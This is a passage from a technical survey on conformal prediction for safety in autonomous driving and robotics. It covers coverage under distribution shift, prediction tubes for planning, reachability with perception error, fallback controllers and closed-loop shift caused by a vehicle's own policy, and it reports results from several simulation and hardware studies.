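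Empty prediction sets, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat as a possible sign of a novel input, are unreliable evidence of one because familiar inputs also get them when $\alpha$ is high, as happened with their traffic signs. Novel inputs also often get labels. With one minus the softmax probability as the score, an advertising poster that the network classifies as "stop" with 99% confidence gets the single label "stop". The one-nearest-neighbour score has a similar weakness because it divides one distance by another. An input at distance 20 from the nearest "limit 60" sign and 40 from the nearest sign of any other class scores 0.5, the same as an input at distances 1 and 2. The monitor therefore accepts both or neither, even though the first input is far from all the training signs.

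### Measured coverage in a shifted driving simulation

Rahaman and colleagues measured how coverage changes in a simulated two-lane corridor. One vehicle has to pass two others, one of which is coming towards it in the same lane. Calibration used one range of speeds and destinations for the other vehicles. In the ten test environments, those vehicles drove slightly faster, and the lateral position of their destinations gradually changed. The predicted regions were meant to contain both vehicles at every step in 90% of runs.

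The researchers compared ordinary calibration data with synthetic data from a generative model, which produces prediction errors for a given environment. The car identifies the environment by how fast the other vehicles move sideways. The researchers trained the model on five of the ten environments and left out the other five. They also tested the synthetic data with and without an extra margin to account for the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors.

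With the ordinary threshold, coverage fell under the shift, and the vehicle often violated its safety condition when it planned its whole route at the start. Using synthetic data without a margin still led to some violations. With the margin, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when coverage was poor.

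The shifts in this experiment were easy to interpolate, since each new environment lay next to ones in the training data. Rahaman and colleagues also had test data from which to estimate the margin, and a car in an unfamiliar city would have no such data. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors kept the computing time below half a second per step, but the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so the method may be too slow to run at that rate.

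The table compares the repairs. Every method except the adaptive one also assumes that the network was fixed before calibration.

| Method | Assumption in place of exchangeable frames | Guarantee | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on whole drives | Drives are exchangeable | Covers every frame of a new drive with probability $1-\alpha$ | Needs many drives; fails on new kinds of drive |
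| Density-ratio weights (Tibshirani and colleagues) | Only the inputs' distribution changes, by a known ratio | Marginal coverage of $1-\alpha$ | Ratio is hard to estimate for images and does not exist for entirely new inputs |
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | None for the bound itself; useful only if highly weighted examples resemble the new one | Coverage of $1-\alpha$ minus a weighted total variation distance | Nobody knows the distance |
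| Worst-case threshold (Aolaritei and colleagues) | Shift stays within chosen limits $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ | Coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every such shift | Limits may be wrong; $\rho$ must be below $\alpha$ |
| Smoothed scores against attacks | Attacker moves the input by at most $r$ | Coverage of $1-\alpha$ under attack | Stickers and other visible changes exceed $r$ |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | None about the data, but the truth becomes known after each step | Long-run miss rate close to $\alpha$ | Allows bursts of misses and useless sets |

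## Does a covered prediction make the whole system safe?

Suppose that conditions have not changed since calibration, so the prediction sets have their stated coverage. The car still has to turn each set into an action. The usual argument for safety starts from two facts. The set $C(X)$ contains the true value $Y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the car chooses an action that is safe for every value in the set. Whenever the set contains the truth, the action is safe, so

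$$P(\text{unsafe action}) \leq P(Y \notin C(X)) \leq \alpha.$$

If the sign reader outputs {limit 60, limit 80}, the car drives at 60, which is legal under either sign. If the interval for an obstacle's distance is 38.2 to 41.8 metres, the car brakes as if the obstacle were 38.2 metres away.

The bound on unsafe actions has the same limits as the coverage behind it. If coverage is an average over day and night, the car may be less safe at night. The bound also depends on conditions that the coverage theorem does not guarantee. Coverage must hold at every moment when the car acts, and some available action must be safe for all the values in the set. The prediction must include everything that matters for safety, since a set of positions for one pedestrian does not cover another whom the detector missed. The engineers' model of what makes an action safe must be correct.

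### Many frames and many components

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. With 99% coverage per frame, 360 prediction sets an hour miss the truth on average. The danger depends on how these misses are spread over time, which the average does not show. Scattered misses last a tenth of a second each, and software that combines several frames may smooth them out. If all 360 are consecutive, the car drives for 36 seconds on wrong predictions.

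If the probability of a miss is at most $\alpha/T$ at each of $T$ steps, the union bound limits the probability of any miss during a manoeuvre to $\alpha$. For a five-second manoeuvre with 50 steps, guaranteeing 99% coverage overall in this way requires 99.98% coverage at each step. That takes at least 4,999 calibration examples for each step and, if errors are normally distributed, makes the intervals 44% wider than they would be with 99% coverage at each step.

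If misses at different steps are independent, the coverage probabilities multiply. Lee and colleagues use this rule in their simulated cruise control. To keep the car safe for ten steps with a probability of 80%, they allow a miss rate of $1 - 0.8^{1/10}$, or 2.2%, at each step. With the union bound the rate would be 2%, so assuming independence makes little difference here. The union bound is most conservative when misses cluster. If a network misjudges a pedestrian either in all 50 frames or in none, a miss rate of 1% per frame gives a 99% probability that every frame is covered. Guaranteeing the same probability with the union bound would take a miss rate 50 times lower.

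The same addition applies to components. If a detector, a distance estimator and a path predictor each have 99% coverage, all three are right with probability at least 97%, however their errors are related. But each figure must hold for the inputs the component actually receives. If engineers calibrated the distance estimator on accurately placed boxes, its coverage may be lower when the detector misplaces a box. They can avoid this problem by calibrating the whole chain together, from the camera image to the final estimate.

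Dependence between errors weakens claims about backup sensors even more. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both miss it in about 11 of 10,000 cases. Each sensor's coverage figure is the same in both scenarios, so engineers need test data in which both sensors observe the same obstacles.

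### Prediction tubes

Engineers can avoid adding up the steps by scoring each path by its largest error. Let $Y_t$ be a pedestrian's true position at step $t$, $\hat{Y}_t$ the predicted position, and $\sigma_t$ the typical error that far ahead. The score of a path is

$$S = \max_{1 \leq t \leq T} \frac{\|Y_t - \hat{Y}_t\|}{\sigma_t}.$$

The engineer computes the threshold $\hat{q}$ from the scores of recorded paths in the usual way, then draws a disc of radius $r_t = \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$ around each predicted position. The discs form a prediction tube, which contains the whole true path with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

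Suppose the typical error grows from 0.1 metres at the next frame to 1 metre after five seconds. If the threshold is 2.4, the tube's radius grows from 0.24 to 2.4 metres. Without the scaling, the largest error would usually occur near the end of a path, so the tube would be far too wide at the start. A 99% tube needs at least 99 recorded paths, as in calibration on whole drives, while the union bound needs 4,999.

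Each tube covers one pedestrian. If five people are crossing and each has a 95% tube, the union bound guarantees only that all five stay inside their tubes with probability at least 75%. Engineers can instead treat a whole scene as one example and take the largest error over all the people in it. This makes the tubes wider, and people the detector missed still have no tube.

### Planning around a tube

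*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines conformal prediction regions with model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. The method works with any path predictor, including recurrent neural networks, and needs recorded paths for calibration. The researchers illustrated it in CARLA, a self-driving simulator, at a crossing full of pedestrians.

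The safety argument rests on the triangle inequality. Let $p_t$ be the car's planned position and $d$ the distance it must keep from a pedestrian. If the planner enforces

$$\|p_t - \hat{Y}_t\| \geq d + r_t \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

then whenever the pedestrian stays within $r_t$ of the predicted position, the car stays at least $d$ away. With $d = 2$ metres and the tube above, the car must keep 2.24 metres from the predicted position at the next frame and 4.4 metres from it after five seconds. For safety conditions other than distance, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the condition can change as the pedestrian moves. Lee and colleagues point out that this kind of assumption, known as Lipschitz continuity, comes on top of the conformal guarantee.

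A car that follows its first plan to the end is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A car that replans at every step uses new predictions that the tube around the first prediction does not cover. But it follows each plan for only one step, so it stays safe if every one-step prediction error is within its limit and the planner always finds a plan. Engineers can therefore calibrate on the largest one-step error in each recorded path. This reasoning assumes that pedestrians move as they did in the recordings, even if the car behaves differently.

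Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint, and the guarantee does not cover what the car does then. For example, if the predictor expects two pedestrians to stand 8 metres apart on opposite sides of the road in five seconds, the forbidden discs, each with a radius of 4.4 metres, overlap and block the road. A lower miss rate makes this more common because it widens the tubes.

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) presents a planner that can always find another plan once it has found the first. Its plans all end at the same fixed time, so the rest of an old plan is a candidate for the new one. In general, the old plan remains acceptable if the new prediction regions lie inside the old ones, but updated predictions can move the regions into the car's path. The paper claims to be the first to combine a guarantee of finding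 another plan with probabilistic safety for arbitrary predictors, and it reports tighter regions than those of Lindemann and colleagues. The car still needs a first plan, and on a crowded street the only one available may be to wait.

### Perception bounds in a control loop

Planning uses bounds on what others will do. A car must also estimate its own state, such as its position in the lane. An error in that estimate affects the steering, which changes the car's state at the next step. Reachability analysis tracks these effects by computing, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in.

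Suppose a car steers so as to remove half of its measured offset from the lane's centre at each step. If $x_k$ is the true offset and $v_k$ the measurement error, then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,(x_k + v_k) = 0.5\,x_k - 0.5\,v_k.$$

If the car starts within 0.4 metres of the centre and the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, the offset is at most $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$ metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two. It never exceeds 0.4 metres, so a car with half a metre to spare stays in its lane. If the error stays within 0.2 metres throughout a run with probability at least 95%, the car stays in its lane for that run with probability at least 95%.

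Geng and colleagues prove the same result for general systems, using error limits that vary by region of the state space. The system can leave the computed sets only if some error exceeds its limit, which happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs. They compared these limits with ones that vary by time step, using a 95% target and 4,000 runs of each system, half of them reserved for testing. The table shows their best results for each kind of limit. Coverage is the share of test runs in which the perception error stayed within its limits.

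| System and limits | Size of reachable sets | Closest approach to a wall | Coverage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by position | 4.36 | – | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.51 | – | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, by position | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 196 hours |

In the Mountain Car simulation, a network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Using different limits for different positions made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were only half a percent smaller, though Geng and colleagues call the improvement significant.

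The racing car's result nevertheless applies to the whole loop. Under its assumptions, the car has at least a 95% probability of staying more than 20 centimetres from the walls throughout a turn of 50 steps, or five seconds. The result assumes that the car follows the bicycle model, a standard simplified model in which the wheels never slip. It also assumes that the throttle is constant and that the car starts in a small region in the middle of the corridor. On a dusty floor, the car could slide into the wall even if every perception error stayed within its limits.

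### Counting failures of the whole system

Another approach is to run the finished system many times from independently chosen starting points, count the failures, and use the exact binomial calculation to get an upper limit on the failure rate. Each run is one example, so errors within a run can depend on each other in any way across frames or components. The count also measures harm directly instead of missed predictions.

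Tabbara and colleagues did this for their simulated car, which overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Its ordinary controller drives straight ahead and doesn't try to avoid other vehicles. A safety filter hands control to the learned safety controller if the predicted next state looks dangerous. The researchers trained five filters and combined them in an ensemble. Each version made 50 runs, and a collision or leaving the road counted as a failure. The last column gives the exact binomial limit for these counts.

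| Controller | Failures | 95% upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 46% | 59% |
| Worst single filter | 22% | 34% |
| Best single filter | 2% | 9.1% |
| Ensemble of five filters | 4% | 12.1% |

The ensemble failed twice and the best filter once, a difference too small to rank them. An engineer who picks the best filter after seeing the results must also correct for having compared five, which raises its limit from 9.1% to 12.6%. The limits apply to a simulation in which the other two vehicles keep a constant speed and never steer, and to the range of starting positions the researchers chose. The calculation does not measure how well either matches conditions on a real road.

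Simulated runs can also estimate the set of states a system might reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows why a probability bound on such an estimate can be misleading. The bound limits how often the system ends up outside the estimated set, but not how far outside. The estimate may therefore miss a thin region that the system rarely enters, even if that region contains an obstacle such as a wall.

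Liu and colleagues also calculated how many runs are needed to find every part of the reachable set to within a distance $r$. For $n$ state variables, a time $T$ and dynamics in which nearby paths separate at a rate of at most $L$, the number grows in proportion to $(e^{LT}/r)^n$, whatever the method of estimation. If $LT = 1$, the starting region is ten times as large as $r$, and the required confidence is 95%, their lower bound for the worst case is about 210 runs with two state variables, 39,000 with four and 7.3 million with six. Real systems may need fewer runs, but an engineer has to show this from knowledge of the dynamics.

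Whole-system trials measure average safety over all runs, so they cannot warn that the current run is becoming unsafe. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues recommend combining verification before deployment with checks during operation. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents such a check for systems that steer directly from camera images. The method predicts the probability that the current run will stay safe over the next frames and calibrates it with conformal prediction. In one version, a network first forecasts the coming images, and a second network classifies them as safe or unsafe. Forecast errors accumulate, so later images look less like the second network's training images and its output becomes less reliable. The researchers therefore adapt the second network to the forecast images during operation.

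### Wrong specifications and wrong dynamics

A planner can satisfy its safety condition and still cause harm if the condition is wrong. For example, a rule to keep 2 metres from the centre of every pedestrian is inadequate for someone pushing a long trolley. The pedestrian's true position can lie inside the tube, and the car can keep 2 metres from that position and still hit the trolley. More calibration data would not reveal the problem, because the scores measure only errors in predicted position.

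Some safety conditions depend on quantities that the sensors cannot observe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. An ordinary camera reveals little about temperature. A classifier that used only the camera's images was right about whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, but most images showed safe wax. When the researchers gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%. With a thermal camera alone, it was 98%.

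Errors in the model of the car's dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a planner uses a braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but a wet road allows only 4. At 54 km/h, the car needs 28 metres to stop instead of 14. It can therefore stop 14 metres past the planned point even if every pedestrian stays inside the predicted tube.

Engineers can also calibrate a bound on the difference between the planned and the actual path. If they give half of the allowed miss rate to this bound and half to the pedestrian predictions, the union bound keeps the chance that either fails within the allowed rate. The calibration runs must then include wet roads, and the planner has to leave room for the worst braking within the bound. Whole-system trials on a real road include the true dynamics, but trials in a simulator repeat any mistake in its physics.

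### The fallback

A monitor that raises an alarm passes the problem to a fallback, such as braking or a simpler controller. If the system is safe whenever the monitor accepts a prediction set that contains the truth, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq \alpha + P(\text{alarm}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1%, the monitor raises an alarm in 5% of situations, and the fallback causes harm in 10% of those. The limit on harm is then 0.6%, of which the fallback contributes 0.5 percentage points. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01% could raise this limit. If the reduction doubles the alarm rate to 10% and the fallback is no safer than before, the limit becomes about 1%.

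Tabbara, Yang and Sibai calibrated their safety filters in this way. Each filter estimates how safe the car would remain if the safety controller took over. Calibration subtracts a margin from the estimate, and the car switches to the safety controller when the result is no longer positive. The conformal bound limits how often the estimate is too high, but it does not ensure that the safety controller avoids a crash. At a miss rate of 6%, the worst filter failed in 22% of runs.

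That filter also had the largest margin. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its caution caused the failures, because it switched early, in states that were rare in the safety controller's training. Across the five filters, the failure rate rose with the margin, from 2% at a margin of 0.87 to 22% at 2.37. But a poor safety controller could also explain both the failures and the large margin, because the margin measures how far the estimate exceeds what the safety controller actually achieves. In that case, a large margin indicates that the safety controller is unreliable, and switching earlier will not fix it.

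The wax experiment gives a clearer example on real hardware. When the robot had only a camera, its safety filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, because the fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan cools it. Kim and colleagues then trained a version to predict thermal images as well, still using only camera images as input. Its fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials, often earlier than necessary because it still had no temperature reading.

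Engineers can reduce dependence on learned fallbacks by designing a simple fallback and proving it safe. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) pairs a conformal planner with a safe fallback controller for situations unlike the calibration data. The safety argument then depends on the fallback, and what counts as safe depends on the vehicle and where it is. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a car on a level crossing, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

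### Misses that do no harm

Coverage counts every miss equally. If the true distance lies 3 metres outside the interval, that is one miss, whether the object is a parked van 80 metres away or a child 10 metres ahead. Two systems with the same coverage can therefore have very different accident rates. Engineers can use conformal risk control to weight misses by their consequences, but they have to decide how serious each kind of miss is.

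Most misses may do no harm, in which case the bound is far too pessimistic. In the cruise-control simulation of Lee and colleagues, the safety condition combines the gap between the cars with their relative speed, and at equal speeds it requires a gap of 20 metres. If the controller is working at its limit and the car in front brakes by 1 metre per second squared more than the bound allows during one 0.01-second step, the violation is equivalent to a gap 5 millimetres too short. The simulation counts this as a failure, although the cars are nowhere near a collision.

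Verification also makes the guarantees more conservative. To save time, Geng and colleagues merge similar branches of the calculation, which makes the reachable sets larger than necessary. For the same racing car and error limits, the guaranteed distance from the wall was 9 centimetres with at most 25 branches and 21 centimetres with up to 100, but the larger calculation took 109 hours instead of 49.

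A pessimistic bound also makes the system refuse some actions that would have been safe. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had the robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A safety check blocked the movement if a network predicted too high a chance of a spill. The researchers calibrated the check on 50 runs that ended in a spill, so that it would wrongly allow about 12% of such movements. With a full bottle, it allowed 14% (7 of 50), which is consistent with the target. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, it blocked 82% of the movements, which made it of little use for pouring. A version with a touch sensor in the gripper offered the same protection, also allowing 14% with a full bottle, but blocked only 40% with an empty one.

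An engineer who wants a safety estimate to account for harmless misses needs to know how often a miss leads to harm, and conformal prediction does not provide that rate. If one missed frame in a thousand caused a collision, a system with 99% coverage at ten frames a second would still have a collision about every three hours.

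## What happens when the system's actions change the data?

The planners described so far rely on pedestrians moving as they did in the calibration recordings, whatever the car does. But people react to cars. The margin around a pedestrian's predicted path determines how close the car drives, and a closer pass may make the pedestrian step further aside, which would change how large the margin needs to be. Once the car adopts a new margin, its calibration data describe how people reacted to a car that drove differently.

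Suppose that when the car plans with a margin of $r$ metres, 90% of pedestrians stay within $1.5 - 0.5r$ metres of their predicted paths. Engineers start with a cautious margin of 2 metres and find that 0.5 metres would have covered 90% of pedestrians. They reduce the margin to 0.5 metres, but the car then passes closer, pedestrians react, and covering 90% of them now takes 1.25 metres. Further recalibrations give margins of 1.25, 0.875 and about 1.06 metres. They converge to 1 metre, where the margin used equals the margin needed, but until then the margin is too small in every other round.

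A distribution shift caused by the system's own actions is called a closed-loop shift. The calibration runs and the new run are not exchangeable because they took place under different driving policies, and recording more runs under the old policy does not change that.

### Closed-loop shift without other agents

The same problem can arise in a room where only the robot moves. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot that detects chairs with a pretrained network and plans a path around them. If engineers calibrate the detector on images from the robot's usual paths and enlarge the detected boxes accordingly, the planner takes wider paths around the chairs. The robot then sees the chairs from positions that are rare or absent in the calibration data, where the detector may make larger errors.

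Their remedy is to calibrate on the worst error from any position. Each room $i$ counts as one example. If $A_i$ is the space that the chairs really occupy and $B_{s,i}$ the space inside the boxes detected from position $s$, the score is the smallest enlargement that works everywhere:

$$U_i = \min\{q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \text{ for every position } s\},$$

where $\Delta_q$ extends each side of a box by $q$. The threshold of these scores holds for any path through a new room from the same source, so changing the planner does not invalidate it. In practice, "every position" means a fixed sample of positions, and the planner has to use the same sample.

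This protection requires much larger boxes. For an 85% target, the margin was 0.73 metres, compared with 0.02 metres for a baseline that averaged errors over positions. To recover some space, the robot combines its views and treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far marks it as occupied. This works if the bound holds, because then no view misses part of a chair. It would fail if the chairs moved between views.

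Dixit and colleagues tested both margins on a four-legged robot in 30 physical layouts of four to eight chairs. The robot hit a chair in 10% of trials with the worst-case margin and in half of them with the baseline margin. That difference is clear, but with three failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The worst-case margin also came from simulated rooms, so the 85% guarantee applies to the real ones only if the simulation represented them well.

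Engineers can test a chair detector from every sampled position because the chair stays the same wherever the robot stands. But a recording of a pedestrian shows only how the person responded to what the car actually did, so engineers cannot use it to check predictions of how the person would have responded to a different action.

### Adding a margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead limit how much the reaction can change from one policy to the next. Their method works in episodes. In episode $j$, the car carries out the same planned manoeuvre many times, and engineers compute a threshold $q_j$ from the largest prediction error in each run. Before changing the plan, they add the largest further error that the change could cause:

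$$r_{j+1} = q_j + M_{j+1}.$$

The size of $M_{j+1}$ comes from Lipschitz assumptions, which limit how fast an output can change with its inputs. Let $x$ be the car's state, $u$ its control input, $y$ the pedestrian's state and $\nu$ the pedestrian's intentions. If $f_Y$ gives the pedestrian's next state, the assumption is

$$\|f_Y(y,x,u,\nu) - f_Y(y',x',u',\nu)\| \leq L_{Yy}\|y-y'\| + L_{Yx}\|x-x'\| + L_{Yu}\|u-u'\|.$$

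A similar condition, with constants $L_{Xx}$ and $L_{Xu}$, applies to the car. Now imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting the old and the new policy. A change in the controls moves the car, which moves the pedestrian, and the differences build up from step to step. Adding them over $T$ steps gives

$$M_{j+1} = \beta_T \max_t \|u_{j+1,t} - u_{j,t}\|, \qquad \beta_T = \Big(L_{Yx}L_{Xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Xx}^t + L_{Yu}\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Yy}^t.$$

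Any pedestrian who stays within $q_j$ of the predicted path under the old policy therefore stays within $q_j + M_{j+1}$ under the new one, so the coverage still holds with the larger radius. This is robust conformal prediction, except that the shift in the data comes from the policy change instead of an attacker. Each new episode then has a two-level guarantee, provided that the planner finds a plan that is safe for the enlarged tube.

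One circle remains, because $M_{j+1}$ depends on the new plan, which depends on the new margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer two ways to solve this. One searches for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition, computing a plan for each candidate. The other assumes that changing the margin by one metre changes the controls by at most $L_U$. With $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$, which must be below 1, the smallest safe margin is

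$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \leq r_j, \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The formula reduces the margin from 2 metres to $(0.5 + 0.5 \times 2)/1.5 = 1$ metre, which is exactly what the pedestrians then need, instead of dropping it to 0.5 metres.

The formula assumes that the plan changes smoothly with the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove this for convex planning problems with a unique, well-behaved solution. Keeping a distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, because the car can pass in front or behind. A slightly larger margin might make the car switch from one to the other, which changes the controls abruptly. The search method does not need this assumption because it compares the actual plans.

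### The car and drone simulations

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second and also moves away from the car, at 0.5 metres per second when the car is 1 metre away and 0.1 metres per second when it is 3 metres away. The path predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. They targeted 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs per episode and 95% confidence for each update.

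| Rule | Recalibrates each episode | Adds a margin for the reaction | Tube coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, by search or formula | Yes | Yes | Held the 90% target |
| Plain recalibration | Yes | No | Near zero in early episodes, then recovered |
| Threshold from the first episode | No | Yes | Fell to near zero |
| Threshold from runs without a reaction | No | No | Fell to near zero |

The robust rules started from a large margin and settled at about 0.78 metres. The rules that kept their initial threshold used a margin of about 0.54 metres, which let the car take a better route but left almost every pedestrian outside the tube.

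Coverage fell so far partly because the simulated pedestrians move almost identically. The random part of their motion adds up to only about 11 centimetres in each direction after five seconds, so a margin that is 24 centimetres too small misses almost all of them. Real people vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly. These pedestrians leave the tube by moving away from the car, so leaving it does not mean a collision.

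In the second simulation, a drone flew among five others, with 200 calibration runs per episode. The formula used $\kappa = 0.6$ and a starting margin of 8 metres. The first threshold was about 1.31 metres, which gave a new margin of $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres. By the fifth update the margin was about 1 metre, and the drone made better progress towards its goal.

Every rule avoided collisions in this simulation, including those without a margin for the other drones' reaction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the training, which taught all the drones to avoid collisions, so the other drones' behaviour changed little when the policy did. The experiment therefore shows that the robust rule can shrink a very cautious margin, but not that safety required the added term.

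The calibration in this test is also weaker than it looks. The researchers computed a 90% threshold for each of the five drones and used the largest, intending the bound to hold for all five at once. As with separate tubes for several pedestrians, the union bound guarantees only 50% coverage for all five drones together.

The gain of 0.6 is also outside the range of the convergence theorem. Apart from sampling error, the theorem bounds the distance from the ideal margin after each episode at $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the distance before it. This factor is below 1 only if $\kappa$ is below 1/3. For $\kappa = 0.6$ it is 3, so the distance could triple without violating the bound. The margin settled anyway, perhaps because it was mostly shrinking, and for episodes in which the margin shrinks the proof gives a smaller factor of $2\kappa/(1+\kappa) = 0.75$. The safety guarantee does not depend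 on convergence, but it requires 0.6 to be a true upper limit on the sensitivity.

The guarantee also covers only one update at a time. If each of 20 updates has 95% confidence, the union bound gives no guarantee for all 20 together. Reaching 95% confidence for all 20 would require 99.75% for each, which raises the Hoeffding correction for 1,000 runs from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

### Iterating towards a fixed point

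*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) recalibrates until the margin stops changing, rather than adding a term for the reaction. At that fixed point, the calibration runs come from the same policy the vehicle will use, so they are exchangeable with new runs and the usual guarantee applies.

Recalibration converges if each round reduces differences between margins. Let $F(q)$ be the distribution of paths when the vehicle uses margin $q$, and let $CP(\mathcal{D})$ be the threshold computed from distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Binny and Dixit measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance that paths must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their assumptions are

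$$W_1\big(F(q_1), F(q_2)\big) \leq L_{\text{MPC}}\,|q_1 - q_2|, \qquad |CP(\mathcal{D}_1) - CP(\mathcal{D}_2)| \leq L_{\text{CP}}\, W_1(\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2).$$

If $L_{\text{MPC}} L_{\text{CP}} < 1$, the process is a contraction and converges to a single fixed point. In the example at the start of this section, a change of 1 metre in the margin changes the next threshold by 0.5 metres, so the swings die out. If pedestrians needed $2.2 - 1.2r$ metres instead, a margin of 1.5 metres would lead to margins of 0.4, then 1.72, then 0.14 metres, and the swings would grow.

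Binny and Dixit say that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be far larger. Suppose 9.5% of pedestrians deviate by 2 metres and the rest hardly at all, so the 90% threshold is close to zero. If another 1% start to deviate by 2 metres, the average path moves by only 2 centimetres, but the threshold jumps to 2 metres. The method can damp such jumps by moving the margin only part of the way towards each new threshold. Moving it halfway would make even the unstable example converge, from 1.5 metres to 0.95 and then 1.005. Until the margin settles, calibration has not shown it to be sufficient.

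The method was tested on simulated vehicles crossing a circular area in opposing directions. Only one vehicle used a conformal margin in the two-vehicle tests, while all three did in the three-vehicle tests. Each method was run 200 times, and a run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. Misses are the share of predictions for which the true position lay outside the predicted region.

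| Test | Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% target | No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Iterative | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Iterative, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% target | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Iterative | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
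| | Iterative, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once gave a margin that was far too large with two vehicles, sometimes leaving them in a deadlock, and too small with three. A closed-loop shift can therefore make the old margin either unsafe or overcautious.

Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods. This is a relative gain, from 88.5% to 97.0% in the three-vehicle test, or 8.5 percentage points. All of it came from the version that also retrained the path predictor in each round. Without retraining, the iterative method succeeded slightly less often than the one-time calibration, and its miss rate was slightly above the 10% target. Its margins also started changing again when the researchers continued past the stopping point, which suggests that the fixed point was unstable.

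The guarantee applies at convergence and does not cover the earlier rounds. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, misses were 71% in the first calibrated round, 27% in the second and 12% in the third, before falling below the target in the fourth. The first calibrated round also had collisions in 5.8% of cases. In a simulator, these rounds only take computing time, but on a street each one would involve real people. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is meant to avoid this by making every episode safe, but it requires stronger assumptions.

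### Reactions of real people

The main difficulty is knowing how strongly people react. Even in the simulation, where the pedestrian's equation is known, the theoretical sensitivity $\beta_T$ is too large to be useful. If the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a $\beta_T$ of about 1.1 for a one-second plan and 190 for a five-second plan. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 metres per second would then add 11 centimetres to the margin for the one-second plan but 19 metres for the five-second plan. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car at no more than 1 metre per second, so its positions in two five-second runs could differ by at most 10 metres.

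Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data. Engineers would run the system with a range of margins and use the steepest change in the other agent's path as the estimate. This is difficult on a real street because the range includes small margins that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The comparison also requires the same person with the same intentions under each policy, which engineers can arrange in a simulator by reusing its random numbers but not on a street.

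People's decisions may not satisfy a Lipschitz condition. A pedestrian might cross if the approaching car leaves a gap of four seconds but wait if the gap is slightly shorter. An arbitrarily small change in the car's speed can then change where the pedestrian is five seconds later by up to 7 metres, at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. Across many pedestrians, the share who cross may still change smoothly. The worst-case thresholds of Aolaritei and colleagues could suit this case better because they allow for arbitrary changes in a small share of examples, but engineers would need to know how that share depends on the car's policy.

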